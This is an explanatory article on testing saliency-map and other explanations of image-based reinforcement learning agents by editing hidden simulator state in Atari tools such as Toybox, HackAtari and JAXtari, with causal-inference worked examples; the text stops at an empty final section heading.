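# Testing Explanations of Vision-Based Agents in Simulators Whose Hidden State Can Be Changed

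## Agents that act from images and the explanations given of them

A vision-based agent chooses its actions from images, usually by passing them through a neural network. Game-playing programs and robot controllers of this kind are hard to explain because the network consists of many numerical weights rather than written rules. Researchers therefore explain them with a heatmap laid over the image or a short account of the strategy the agent seems to follow. When the images come from a simulator, researchers can also test the explanation by changing something in the simulated world, having the simulator draw the new scene, and checking whether the agent responds as the explanation predicts.

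One well-known explanation concerns Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) reported that its agent DQN had learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could get behind the bricks and knock them out from the back, and called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, produced heatmaps for their own Breakout agent. At first, the part of the network that estimates future score was fairly insensitive to the picture. Twenty frames later it had become sensitive to the far left of the wall, and it stayed so for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches in and out of a "tunneling mode". This could easily be read as saying that agents aim at tunnels, a claim that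 Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later tested in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by moving the tunnel.

### From the game's state to the agent's behaviour

Agents like these learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives an image, takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps images to actions. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent earns more reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 (Greydanus and colleagues used 0.99).

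The network outputs a score for each available action. In many agents these scores are logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities, and the network also outputs a value V, its estimate of the discounted reward still to come. DQN-family agents output Q-values instead. Q(x, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking action a on seeing image x, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. One still image cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the network usually receives the last few images together, called a frame stack. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) used the last four in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Other agents, including the one Greydanus and colleagues studied, carry a memory from step to step. A rollout is a run of the agent and game together over many steps.

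The standard benchmark for this work is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on an open-source Atari 2600 emulator and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE supplies a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high in 128 colours, accepts 18 joystick actions, and typically returns the change in score as the reward. By 2017 it had become popular, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) discusses how differently research groups were using it to evaluate their agents. Researchers still use Atari games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compares four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman.

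Behind each Atari screen lies very little. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, and the game code on the cartridge takes up a few kilobytes more. The variables that a simulator keeps internally, such as the ball's position, the score and the list of bricks still standing, make up its latent state s. A single one of them, say the ball's height, is a latent factor. A rendering function F draws the image from the state. Atrey and colleagues set out the whole system as a causal graph, and for an agent with a stack of four frames one turn of it looks like this:

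- xₜ = F(sₜ): the simulator draws the image.
- zₜ = f(xₜ₋₃, …, xₜ): the network turns the frame stack into logits.
- aₜ is a random draw from softmax(zₜ): the agent acts.
- sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ): the rules of the game, here written T, produce the next state.

Behaviour is what an observer sees after this loop has run for a while. "Digging a tunnel" names a long series of small paddle movements, none of which digs a tunnel by itself. The graph also shows that the ball's height can influence an action only through pixels, because the network has no other access to the state. Working back from pixels to state is harder, since a person could describe the same patch of screen as a gap in the wall, the left side of the screen, or the place where the ball last struck.

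### Four ways to compute a saliency map

*TalkToAgent* (2025) sorts research on explaining these agents into work on the importance of input features, expected outcomes, counterfactuals and descriptions of whole policies. Saliency maps, which belong to the first group, are heatmaps that show how much each region of the image affects the agent's output. The methods below define that effect differently.

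Jacobian saliency uses the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to show which areas of a photograph mattered to an image classifier, and Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried it over to Atari. For every pixel of the input frames they computed

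|∂V(x) / ∂x|,

the size of the change in value per unit of change in that pixel. The reasoning is that close to any given image x₀ the network is approximately linear, so that V(x) ≈ w·x + b, and the gradient is the list of weights w. Wang and colleagues made a second map in the same way for the advantage, A = Q − V, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average prospects. In the racing game Enduro the value map lit up along the road towards the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage map lit up mainly when a car was directly ahead. The method is cheap and has a clear mathematical meaning, but only for very small changes. Greydanus and colleagues objected that following the gradient tends to lead away from anything that looks like a real game screen, and that the resulting maps are hard to interpret.

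Their own method, perturbation saliency, makes a larger change that a person can picture. For a location (i, j) it produces a copy of the current frame with a small blurred patch:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(x) ⊙ M.

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that peaks at (i, j) and fades out around it. The network then processes the blurred copy, and the saliency of the location is

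S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²,

half the squared distance between the logits before and after. The same formula with V in place of z gives a map for the value. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which on their 80-by-80 input comes to 256 blurred copies per frame. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's location less certain, and a large S means that the policy was sensitive to it. The blur affects the current frame only, so whatever the agent's memory holds from earlier frames stays intact.

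The formula would count a blur as salient even if it raised all the logits equally, which would leave the agent's choice unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Some later variants are meant to isolate the effect on the action being explained. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one from 2020 that builds its maps from two properties, specificity and relevance.

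Object saliency works with whole things instead of patches. Iyer and colleagues slid a small template picture of each game object across the screen to find where it occurred, painted the object over with the background colour, and compared the Q-values:

w = Q(x, a) − Q(x without the object, a).

A positive w marks a "good" object, one whose presence raises the reward the agent expects, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. In Ms. Pacman, a pellet should have a positive w and a dangerous ghost a negative one. Computing the map for a screen with k objects takes 2k passes through the network. However, painting over an object may produce a screen that the game could never draw.

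An object can affect an agent's Q-values without affecting which action it chooses. Wang and colleagues reported that after training on the game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04. If removing an object lowered every Q-value by 1, the object would look very important on an object saliency map of such an agent, but the agent would choose the same action with or without it.

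Attention saliency involves no change to the image. It reads off weights inside a network that has a special layer for the purpose, so it applies only to agents built that way. In the design of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the first layers turn the image into a coarse grid with two vectors at each location, a key k and a value v. (This v is a bundle of image features and has nothing to do with the estimate V.) Another part of the network, working from its memory of earlier steps, issues a query vector q. The attention weight of a location is

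A(i, j) = exp(q·k(i, j)) / Σ exp(q·k(i′, j′)),

where the sum runs over all locations, so the weights add up to 1. The layer then passes on a single vector, Σ A(i, j) v(i, j). Four queries run side by side, each with a map of its own. Everything the agent takes from the image has to go through these sums, which means that a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The restriction did not cost much in performance: over 57 Atari games the agent's median score was 407.1% on a scale normalised to human play, against 284.5% for the better of two agents without the layer.

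Mott and colleagues warned, however, that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". One reason is that the vector at each grid location comes from layers that have already mixed in neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, so a bright spot on the ball may reflect information about more than the ball.

The methods measure different things, so they can disagree about the same agent and the same frame. Beylier and colleagues mainly used another technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes an output score backwards through the layers to the pixels. They repeated their main results with gradient and perturbation maps because there is no known correct map to check any of them against.

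Besides heatmaps, explanations can take the form of counterfactual images or written rationales. Olson and colleagues (2019, cited by Atrey and colleagues) trained a generative network to produce counterfactual images, which are altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently. Written rationales can come from fixed rules that turn object saliency maps into sentences, as in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020), or from a language model that answers a user's questions, as in *TalkToAgent*.

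### Explanations as causal claims

The claim that an agent aims at the tunnel implies that the tunnel's position affects what the agent does. If the tunnel had been on the other side, the agent would have sent the ball there. The weaker claim that an agent uses the ball to decide where to move also implies that the agent could have acted differently if the ball had been elsewhere. Both explanations therefore imply something about the agent's behavior in a counterfactual state, which is a state that differs in a chosen respect from one that occurred.

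In causal theory, an intervention, written do(variable = value), sets a variable to a chosen value from outside instead of waiting for the value to occur. The tunnel claim predicts how the agent's actions will change under do(tunnel position = right).

Perturbation and object saliency also use interventions, but they change the image, do(x = x′), and leave the ball and tunnel where they were in the latent state. The researcher learns how much blurring a patch changed the logits. The reader of the heatmap also infers that the patch matters because it shows a tunnel, that the network represents tunnels internally, and that this representation guides the paddle over the next several seconds. Computing the map doesn't test any of these inferences.

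Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers use saliency maps to draw conclusions about agents' behaviour. In 90 papers they found 46 claims based on such maps, all from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, 40 also offered an explanation, and 3 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some of the explanations are hard to test by experiment. One, about a Seaquest agent, is that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is not obvious what observation would show that the agent had not misunderstood.

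Nikulin and colleagues, also in the survey, gave two accounts of tunnelling in Breakout for two versions of their agent. The first version's attention moved to the end of the tunnel once it was complete, which they read as a sign that the agent regarded shooting through it as a good strategy. They speculated that the second version had no concept of a tunnel and simply struck wherever it had already managed to strike. In ordinary play, an agent would behave much the same under either account, since a tunnel is a place the ball has struck repeatedly. Its behaviour would differ on a wall with an open tunnel on one side and a shallow dent on the other, but a researcher might wait a long time for a suitable wall to appear.

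A heatmap can also lead researchers to replace one explanation with another. Greydanus and colleagues first thought, from watching their Pong agent, that it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The saliency map showed strong sensitivity to the agent's own paddle and hardly any to the approaching ball, so they concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictability of the game with a precise series of moves. The second explanation may well be better, but it is inferred from the map, and the survey lists no experiment that supports it. People also don't read these maps very accurately. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short clips of Ms. Pacman, each with three frames of object saliency, and asked whether the maps belonged to the clip. The participants were right 61% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

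Nobody knows the network's true reasons, so there is nothing to compare a heatmap with to judge whether it is faithful. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they had planted the answer themselves by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make. More recently, Beylier and colleagues write that their saliency summaries cannot on their own establish that the policy uses the highlighted features, so they pair the summaries with tests of behaviour.

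How far such tests can go depends on the environment. An intervenable simulator lets the researcher read the latent state, change it and continue the game from the changed state. An observation-only environment supplies images and rewards but no way to change the state behind them. ALE falls between the two. Its users can read the console's memory, and they can save and restore the state of a game, so they can replay one moment many times with different actions. But restoring a saved state only brings back a situation the game has already reached, so it can't be used to move the tunnel to the other side of the wall.

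## How a simulator's hidden state can be changed

To move the tunnel, a researcher needs a game whose saved state can be edited and reloaded. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) built one in *TOYBOX* by rewriting Breakout from scratch. They argued that a trained agent is software and needs testing like any other software, which is hard when both the agent and the game are black boxes. A longer paper with the same main title (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) described a suite of three games: Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game much like Pac-Man but with simpler rules.

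### Pausing, editing and resuming a game

An experiment in Toybox has five steps:

1. **Pause.** The researcher stops the game between two frames, either at the start or at a moment the agent has reached by playing.
2. **Export.** Toybox writes out its variables as JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. One part, called State, holds everything that may change from frame to frame, such as the position of the ball. The other, called Config, holds what normally stays the same for a whole game, such as the way the enemies move.
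3. **Edit.** The researcher changes one or more of the values. This is the intervention do(variable = value).
4. **Resume.** Toybox loads the edited variables and draws the new scene, and play continues from there. The agent gets the new image in the same way as any other.
5. **Log.** The researcher records what the agent does next. The score alone may miss the behaviour in question, so in a Space Invaders experiment Tosch and colleagues also logged the horizontal position of the agent's cannon.

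One run is rarely enough, because many agents choose their actions partly at random. Foley and colleagues ran 30 trials of each condition. In each trial, the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play, and the trial counted as a failure if the agent lost its life or ran out of time.

Tosch and colleagues print the code for one experiment, which tests whether an Amidar agent has learned to avoid enemies. The code exports the Config and empties the list of enemies with the line `config['enemies'] = []`. A loop then adds five enemies of a different type, which chase the player once it enters their line of sight. Each new entry needs a starting position, a starting direction, a current direction and an initially empty field for sightings of the player. The code then writes the Config back, restarts the game, and logs every step as the agent plays 30 trials. None of this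 requires recompiling the game or knowing Rust, the language the game is written in. The experiments in the paper took fewer than 200 lines of code, not counting the code for loading the agents.

Training an agent takes tens of millions of frames, so a slow replacement for ALE would have found few users. On a MacBook Air, Toybox ran Breakout at 230 thousand frames a second, compared with 52 thousand for ALE. The figures were 250 thousand and 61 thousand for Amidar, and 120 thousand and 55 thousand for Space Invaders. Researchers usually connect agents to games through a Python interface called OpenAI Gym, which slowed both systems by around 95% and removed much of Toybox's advantage. Through Gym, Breakout ran at 7.2 thousand frames a second in Toybox and 3.4 thousand in ALE.

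### Whether a rewritten game is still the same game

A rewritten game may differ from the original in ways that matter to an agent. Foley and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to match the Atari originals bug for bug, because much of a game's behaviour comes from the console's hardware and from lookup tables. The source code is also unavailable, no formal specification exists, and even the informal specifications contain errors (the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that isn't in the game).

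Tosch and colleagues fed the same sequence of actions to both versions of each game and compared the screens, which looked alike but did not match exactly. Atari enthusiasts also tried the games during development, but the team did not accept their impressions as a measure of fidelity because people and neural networks have trouble with different things.

They instead used trained agents to compare each rewritten game with the original. For each game, they trained 30 agents for 50 million steps each, ten with each of three standard algorithms (a2c, acktr and ppo2), using different random seeds. Each agent then played 30 games. If the rewritten game poses the same problem as the original, the agents should get similar scores in both and rank in roughly the same order, and on the whole they did. One Breakout agent trained with acktr performed very poorly, with average scores below 2. The Space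 Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox contains only the first level, while the agents in ALE played on into later ones.

Similar scores are reasonable evidence that the two versions are about equally hard to learn, but weaker evidence that any particular situation plays out the same way in both. A ball could leave the edge of the paddle at a slightly different angle without much effect on an average over 30 games. According to the Toybox repository, both the ALE and Toybox versions have idiosyncrasies. Such differences matter little for a claim about an agent trained and tested in Toybox, but they matter more when a researcher wants to extend the result to agents trained in ALE.

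### Editing the memory of the original game

Another way to change the state is to keep the original program and edit the 128 bytes of memory it uses. This leaves the physics unchanged, but someone has to find out what each byte means. AtariARI, a tool from 2019, gave the memory locations of many objects' properties. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) went further and turned the bytes into a list of the objects on screen, with each object's category, position, size and colour.

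To match bytes in the games' memory to objects on the screen, the researchers had people, random agents and trained agents play the games while a separate program tracked the objects in the image by their colours. They then looked for correlations between each object's properties and each byte. They could also change a byte and watch what happened on the screen, which is useful because two bytes may both follow an object's position when only one of them controls it.

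A byte can also encode more than one latent factor. Some bytes combine an object's orientation, its category and part of its position, so a careless edit meant to move the object could also turn it around. In the platform game Kangaroo, the memory stores the player's height as a category instead of a coordinate. OCAtari applies the necessary offsets and conversions when it reads the memory.

As a check, Delfosse and colleagues compared the memory-based list with the image-based one over seven games. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, was 93.9%. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since the memory keeps track of objects that blink or are hidden behind others, whereas the image shows only what is visible at that moment. Reading the memory was also about 50 times faster than analysing the image. By February 2024, the memory method covered 44 games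 by the authors' count. The first version of *OCAtari* (2023) already let users change the memory to create specific or novel situations, and the package has a function for this, `set_ram`.

Many of the same researchers then built a collection of ready-made edits, presented in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024). In the road-crossing game Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive side by side in a column.

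In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves up or down to follow the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. An agent could therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and ordinary play would show little sign of this. HackAtari's LazyEnemy variation breaks this correlation by keeping the opponent still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back.

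The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the program does not use the value and replaces it at the next step. The 2024 version of HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine its direction. If the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari returns the opponent's paddle to the height it had when it touched the ball.

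Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a shorter rule that reads the ball's horizontal speed directly from memory:

if ball speedₜ > 0, set paddle heightₜ = paddle heightₜ₋₁.

A positive speed means the ball is moving towards the agent. The rule runs at every step, and the rest of the game is unchanged. Agents trained on ordinary Pong do much worse against the lazy opponent, even though the change should make the game easier.

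HackAtari started with 50 variations on 16 games in 2024 and had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games by May 2025. Some edits apply once, when a game starts, and others apply at every step. A third type changes the reward. This is useful for training, but it doesn't change the hidden state, so it is of little use for studying an agent that has already been trained. According to the 2025 paper by Delfosse and colleagues, editing the memory adds negligible time to running the emulator.

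Editing memory can change only what the game stores there. The ladder positions in Kangaroo and the mazes in Ms. Pacman are fixed and are not stored in memory. HackAtari can switch Ms. Pacman to another of its built-in mazes, but a researcher cannot open a gap in one particular wall by editing memory, because no byte corresponds to that wall.

### Edits that the game overwrites

Edits to cell 50 in Pong do not last, and neither do edits to enemy positions in Amidar. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching Amidar that its enemies move in fixed loops, probably using a lookup table. If a researcher moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps back to its usual path one step later.

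The reason lies in the transition rule T. Suppose that pₜ is an enemy's position and vₜ its velocity. Under an ordinary rule of motion,

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ,

so an enemy that starts from a new position carries on from there. Under a lookup table,

pₜ₊₁ = table(t + 1),

and the current position does not appear on the right-hand side at all. The intervention do(pₜ = p′) changes one image and then disappears. An agent that ignores the displaced enemy may have failed to notice the danger, or the danger may have gone before it had time to respond. Logging the edited variable for a few frames after the change is a cheap way to tell which of these happened.

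A researcher who wants the change to last can look for the variable that determines the position, as with cell 21 in Pong. Tosch and colleagues instead replaced the rule that moves the enemies in Amidar. Their version has four such rules: enemies can follow the lookup table, move diagonally and bounce off the edges of the board (as people commonly believe the original enemies do), pick a random direction at each junction, or move towards a player in sight. Under the last three, an enemy's next position depends on its current one, so placing it close to the player has a lasting effect.

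A tester can also write the same value again at every step, as HackAtari does to keep the oxygen in Seaquest at 100%. This changes the game's rules as well as its state, which can affect how to interpret a test. Suppose someone claims that a Seaquest agent surfaces because its oxygen is running low. A good test would set the oxygen to a low value once and then let it fall as usual. If the oxygen were instead held low for the whole game, it would never run out, a situation the agent has never encountered.

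Even an edit that lasts can give an agent with a frame stack unrealistic input. Just after the change, the stack contains several images of the old scene and one of the new, so an enemy that the edit moved across the board seems to have made an impossible leap. The problem disappears once the old images have left the stack, and changing the state at the start of a game avoids it.

### Rewriting games so that the rules can change too

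The limits of memory editing led the Darmstadt group back to rewriting games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) presents Atari games written in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. As of October 2026, the project, formerly called JAXAtari, has 45 games, compared with three in Toybox.

Toybox keeps the state inside a running game until the researcher exports it, whereas in JAXtari the state is an ordinary object that passes through the researcher's program at every step. In the JAXtari documentation's example, the program passes the current state and an action to the function `step`, which returns the next observation, the next state and the reward. The observation in that example is a list of object features, but it can also be an image. The researcher can therefore edit the state between two calls without pausing the game. The state also includes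 the key from which the game generates its random numbers. A researcher can copy a state, edit one copy and continue both from the same key, so that chance is less likely to account for a difference between them.

JAXAtari has two types of reusable modification. An internal modification replaces part of the game's code or constants before the game starts. A post-step modification adjusts the state after each step. Delfosse and colleagues show how to remove the monkeys from Kangaroo with either one. The internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. The post-step version lets that function run, then switches the monkeys off again after each step. Internal modifications can also make changes that HackAtari cannot, such as moving Kangaroo's ladders to the centre of the screen, mirroring their positions or adding a fourth ladder to each level. Researchers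 can combine modifications, and an example in JAXAtari's *Basic Usage* creates a Pong game with a lazy opponent in a shifted position in one line.

JAXtari's ready-made modifications are unevenly spread across games. Amidar, Asterix, Berzerk and Riverraid have none yet. Breakout has eight, which change colours, the size of the paddle, the speed of the ball and its tendency to drift or fall. None of them rearranges the bricks, so anyone who wants to move a tunnel through the bricks has to write the edit themselves.

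JAXtari uses a longer procedure than Toybox to check that its games match the originals. A language model first compiles a specification of each game from ALE's documentation and the Atari manuals. A second model compares the code with the specification and lists any missing or extra rules. People then review the results and play the two versions side by side.

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes. Reversing the direction of a row of ice normally removes one block from the igloo. The second model flagged an undocumented exception in the code, where reversing removes no blocks once the igloo is complete. Human testers found the same exception in the original game.

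As a final check, the team trained agents with the PPO algorithm in 15 games, using three random seeds, and compared their learning curves with those of agents trained in ALE. The curves had similar shapes and the final scores were of the same order of magnitude. The same order of magnitude is a fairly loose standard, since one score could still be several times the other.

Delfosse and colleagues write that small differences in implementation and in random numbers prevent agents trained in one simulator from transferring directly to another. To test a published explanation of an ALE agent on that same agent, a researcher therefore has to edit ALE's memory. The alternative is to train a new agent in the rewritten game and assume that the explanation also applies to it.

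JAXtari does not distribute Atari's original graphics. Users without a licence for them can play with plain coloured rectangles, which preserve the rules of the game but look very different to an agent that acts from images.

JAXtari's main practical advantage is speed. In the paper's comparison, it processed about five times as many steps a second as the fastest versions of the emulator for agents that learn from pixels. At that speed, an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. The training speedup advertised in the documentation is much larger, at up to 16,000 times. The drawback is the labour of rewriting every game, which is why the suite still lacks some of the 57 games that researchers usually use.

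| | Toybox | HackAtari | JAXtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a researcher can change | Any variable in three games, and settings such as enemy movement | Values in the console's 128 bytes, and the reward | Variables, rules, layouts and graphics in 45 games |
| Fidelity to ALE | Similar agent scores and rankings; one level of Space Invaders | Runs the original program | Similar learning curves in 15 games; no exact match |
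| Cost | Rewriting each game | Decoding each game's memory; almost no slowdown | Rewriting and checking each game; a graphics processor for full speed |
| What stays hidden | Small departures from the original physics | Layouts and rules outside the memory; bytes nobody has decoded | Small departures in timing, collisions and rare events |

### Observation-only interfaces

In 2019 Tosch and colleagues wrote that none of their tests were possible in ALE, because each one resumed play from an arbitrary modified state. The 2018 paper had more cautiously called such tests untestable in ALE "without significant time invested into reverse-engineering RAM locations", and other researchers did that reverse-engineering over the next few years. One of the 2019 tests removed shields in Space Invaders to see whether the agent would make more use of the remaining ones. HackAtari can now remove the shields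 from the original game, or shift them by one or three pixels, while the game runs in ALE.

The program on the Space Invaders cartridge had not changed, so whether an environment is observation-only depends on the interface each researcher has to it. Even Toybox would be observation-only for someone who received only images and rewards from it. ALE also allows a few interventions through switches that select a game's mode and difficulty, but these offer only the variants that the original programmers included.

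Other tests from 2019 would still be awkward in ALE. To make Amidar's enemies chase the player, a researcher would need a separate program to calculate each enemy's position and write it into memory at every step, before the lookup table could put the enemy back.

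## What changing the state shows that watching cannot

An agent can do its task almost perfectly and still rely on the wrong cue. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training mazes, the floor (grass or sand) always matched the side the reward was on. In agent B's, the two varied independently. The researchers first watched both agents in mazes where floor and reward matched. With the reward on the left, each agent went left with an estimated probability of 0.996.

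They then moved the reward without changing the floor. Agent B still went to the reward (probability 0.996), but agent A went to a left-hand reward with a probability of only 0.536, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, B's choice did not follow it at all, but A's followed it at least 98% of the time, so A had learned to go by the floor.

The reason watching misses this is visible in the arithmetic. The probability that an agent goes left when the reward is on the left is an average over floor types f:

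- **Watching:** Σ P(left | f, reward left) · P(f | reward left)
- **Setting the reward's location:** Σ P(left | f, reward left) · P(f)

In the matched mazes, only one type of floor occurs with a left-hand reward. The other floor gets a weight of zero, so the average excludes the agent's behaviour on it. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the missing combination never appears.

### The effect of a factor

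Let sᵢ be a latent factor and Y an outcome that the researcher records. The effect of changing the factor from v to v′ is

E[Y | do(sᵢ = v′)] − E[Y | do(sᵢ = v)],

where E stands for the average over many runs. A researcher who only watches can calculate the same expression without the do, which compares moments when the factor happened to be v′ with moments when it happened to be v. These moments may also differ in other ways. The two calculations agree when nothing else influences both the factor and the outcome, for example when the game chooses the factor at random.

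Researchers usually estimate the effect with paired runs. They save a state, copy it, edit sᵢ in one copy, and run both copies with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, so that the runs start out differing only in the edit. The copies have to include the agent's memory or frame stack as well as the state of the game. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe saves both, and can rewind a run to any step and start a new branch there. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated edits within a single run if the agent has memory, since it can carry traces of earlier edits forward.

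Pairing saves a lot of computation. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why for epidemic simulations, and the same mathematics applies to games. If Y and Y′ are the outcomes without and with the edit, the average difference over M pairs has variance

(1/M) · [Var(Y′) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(Y′, Y)].

The covariance is large when luck that helps one run also helps the other. If, for example, the scores had a variance of 100 in each condition and a covariance of 80, the variance of the estimate would be 40/M with pairing and 200/M without it. Twenty pairs would then give as precise an estimate as 100 runs of each kind with unrelated seeds.

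Using the same seed does not guarantee that both runs have the same random events. Many programs take all their random numbers from a single sequence, and each part of the program uses the next number when it needs one. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that protects person 1. Without the vaccine, the program uses the first number to decide whether person 1 is infected, the second to set the incubation time, and the third to decide whether person 2 is infected. With the vaccine, the program doesn't need an incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and not in the other, although the vaccine had nothing to do with them. Deleting a randomly moving enemy from a game can shift the numbers in the same way, including the ones the agent uses to choose its actions.

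The average effect over many runs is still correct, but individual pairs are no longer fair comparisons, and pairing saves less computation. In a simulation of births and maternal deaths, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) shows that paired runs were less closely correlated when they shared only a seed than when their random numbers were matched event by event.

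Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "enemy 3, step 40". Deleting enemy 2 then doesn't change enemy 3's random numbers. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same before and after an edit. If an edit makes an enemy reach a junction two steps late, its random turn there could keep the number for the junction or take the number for the new step. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling choice that nobody can automate.

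They also suggest a placebo test, in which the edit draws extra random numbers but changes nothing in the simulated world. If the two runs differ, they are no longer using the same random numbers for the same events. If the runs match, that is evidence that their random numbers are still aligned, but not proof.

### Measuring one step or a whole rollout

The researcher can measure the outcome Y at a single step by rendering the edited scene, passing it through the network once and comparing the logits, Q-values or saliency map with those for the unedited scene. Atrey and colleagues reduce a saliency map to one number by averaging the saliency in a box centred on an object's position, which Toybox provides. Because the game does not advance, its randomness does not affect the result, and for most networks one pair of images gives the exact difference for that state. Other states may not give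 a similar difference.

Researchers also use one-step edits to test world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a set amount to one state variable, such as an object's position or velocity, and has the simulator produce the next observation. It then tests whether the world model can match its prediction to that observation.

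A rollout outcome is what happens when the game continues after the edit, such as the total reward, whether the agent survives, or the path it takes. Rollouts include effects that take time to appear, like those of an enemy that is still around the corner when the edit is made. They also include effects that don't depend on the agent's decisions. Removing an enemy can lengthen the life of an agent that ignores enemies, because there is one fewer to run into. A researcher can check for this by replaying the actions from the unedited run in the edited game, where any difference in survival comes from the game alone.

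One-step and rollout outcomes can disagree and both be correct. An edit may change the action scores by too little to change any action, so the rollout will be unchanged. Or it may change just one action, which can end the game if it makes the agent miss the ball.

### A worked example with a brake light

The following example uses invented numbers. In a driving game, the car ahead is near in half of the frames and far in the other half. The game turns on that car's brake light with probability 0.98 when the car is near and 0.02 when it is far. The agent brakes whenever the light is on and ignores distance. A researcher who doesn't know this wants to find out whether the agent brakes because the car ahead is near.

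| What the researcher does | How often the agent brakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Watches ordinary play | Near 0.98, far 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Sets the distance and lets the light respond | Near 0.98, far 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Sets the distance and holds the light on | Near 1, far 1 | 0 |
| Sets the distance and holds the light off | Near 0, far 0 | 0 |
| Sets the light and leaves the distance alone | On 1, off 0 | 1 |

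Setting the distance while the light responds gives the same result as watching, even though it is an intervention. It measures the total effect of distance on braking, including any effect through other variables. In this game, the distance affects braking by changing the light.

Holding the light fixed removes that route and leaves the direct effect of distance:

CDE(ℓ) = E[Y | do(distance = near, light = ℓ)] − E[Y | do(distance = far, light = ℓ)].

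This is the definition of the controlled direct effect from the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), applied to this example. To measure the effect, the researcher has to set the light's value after the game updates it and before the game draws the image.

The claim being tested determines which effect matters. The total effect of 0.96 supports the claim that the agent slows down when the car ahead gets closer, at least while brake lights work as usual. The direct effect of 0 refutes the claim that the agent judges distance, so it might not slow down behind a parked car with its lights off.

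A careful observer could have found this out without editing anything. The light and the distance would disagree in about 20 of 1,000 frames, and the agent would have followed the light in all of them. But the observer would have to suspect the light and record it, and would have only those few frames to judge from. Déletang and colleagues' matched mazes had no such frames.

The direct effect can also depend on the value at which the other factor is held. Imagine a second agent that brakes only when the car is near and the light is on. The direct effect of distance is 1 with the light held on and 0 with it held off, while the total effect is 0.98. Subtracting the direct effect from the total to calculate the part that passes through the light would give either −0.02 or 0.98. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) rejects this subtraction partly for that reason.

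Judea Pearl's natural indirect effect, restated in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), avoids the subtraction. It measures how behavior changes when the car stays far away but the light takes the value it would have had if the car were near. The agent that responds only to the light would then brake 98% of the time instead of 2%, so the effect through the light is 0.96, the same as the total effect.

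*A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that no physical experiment can observe some of the quantities behind this definition. Here, the same car would have to be near and far at the same moment. A simulator that can copy its state avoids this problem. The researcher moves the car near in one copy, records the light's value, and writes that value into another copy where the car is still far away.

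### What control of the state adds

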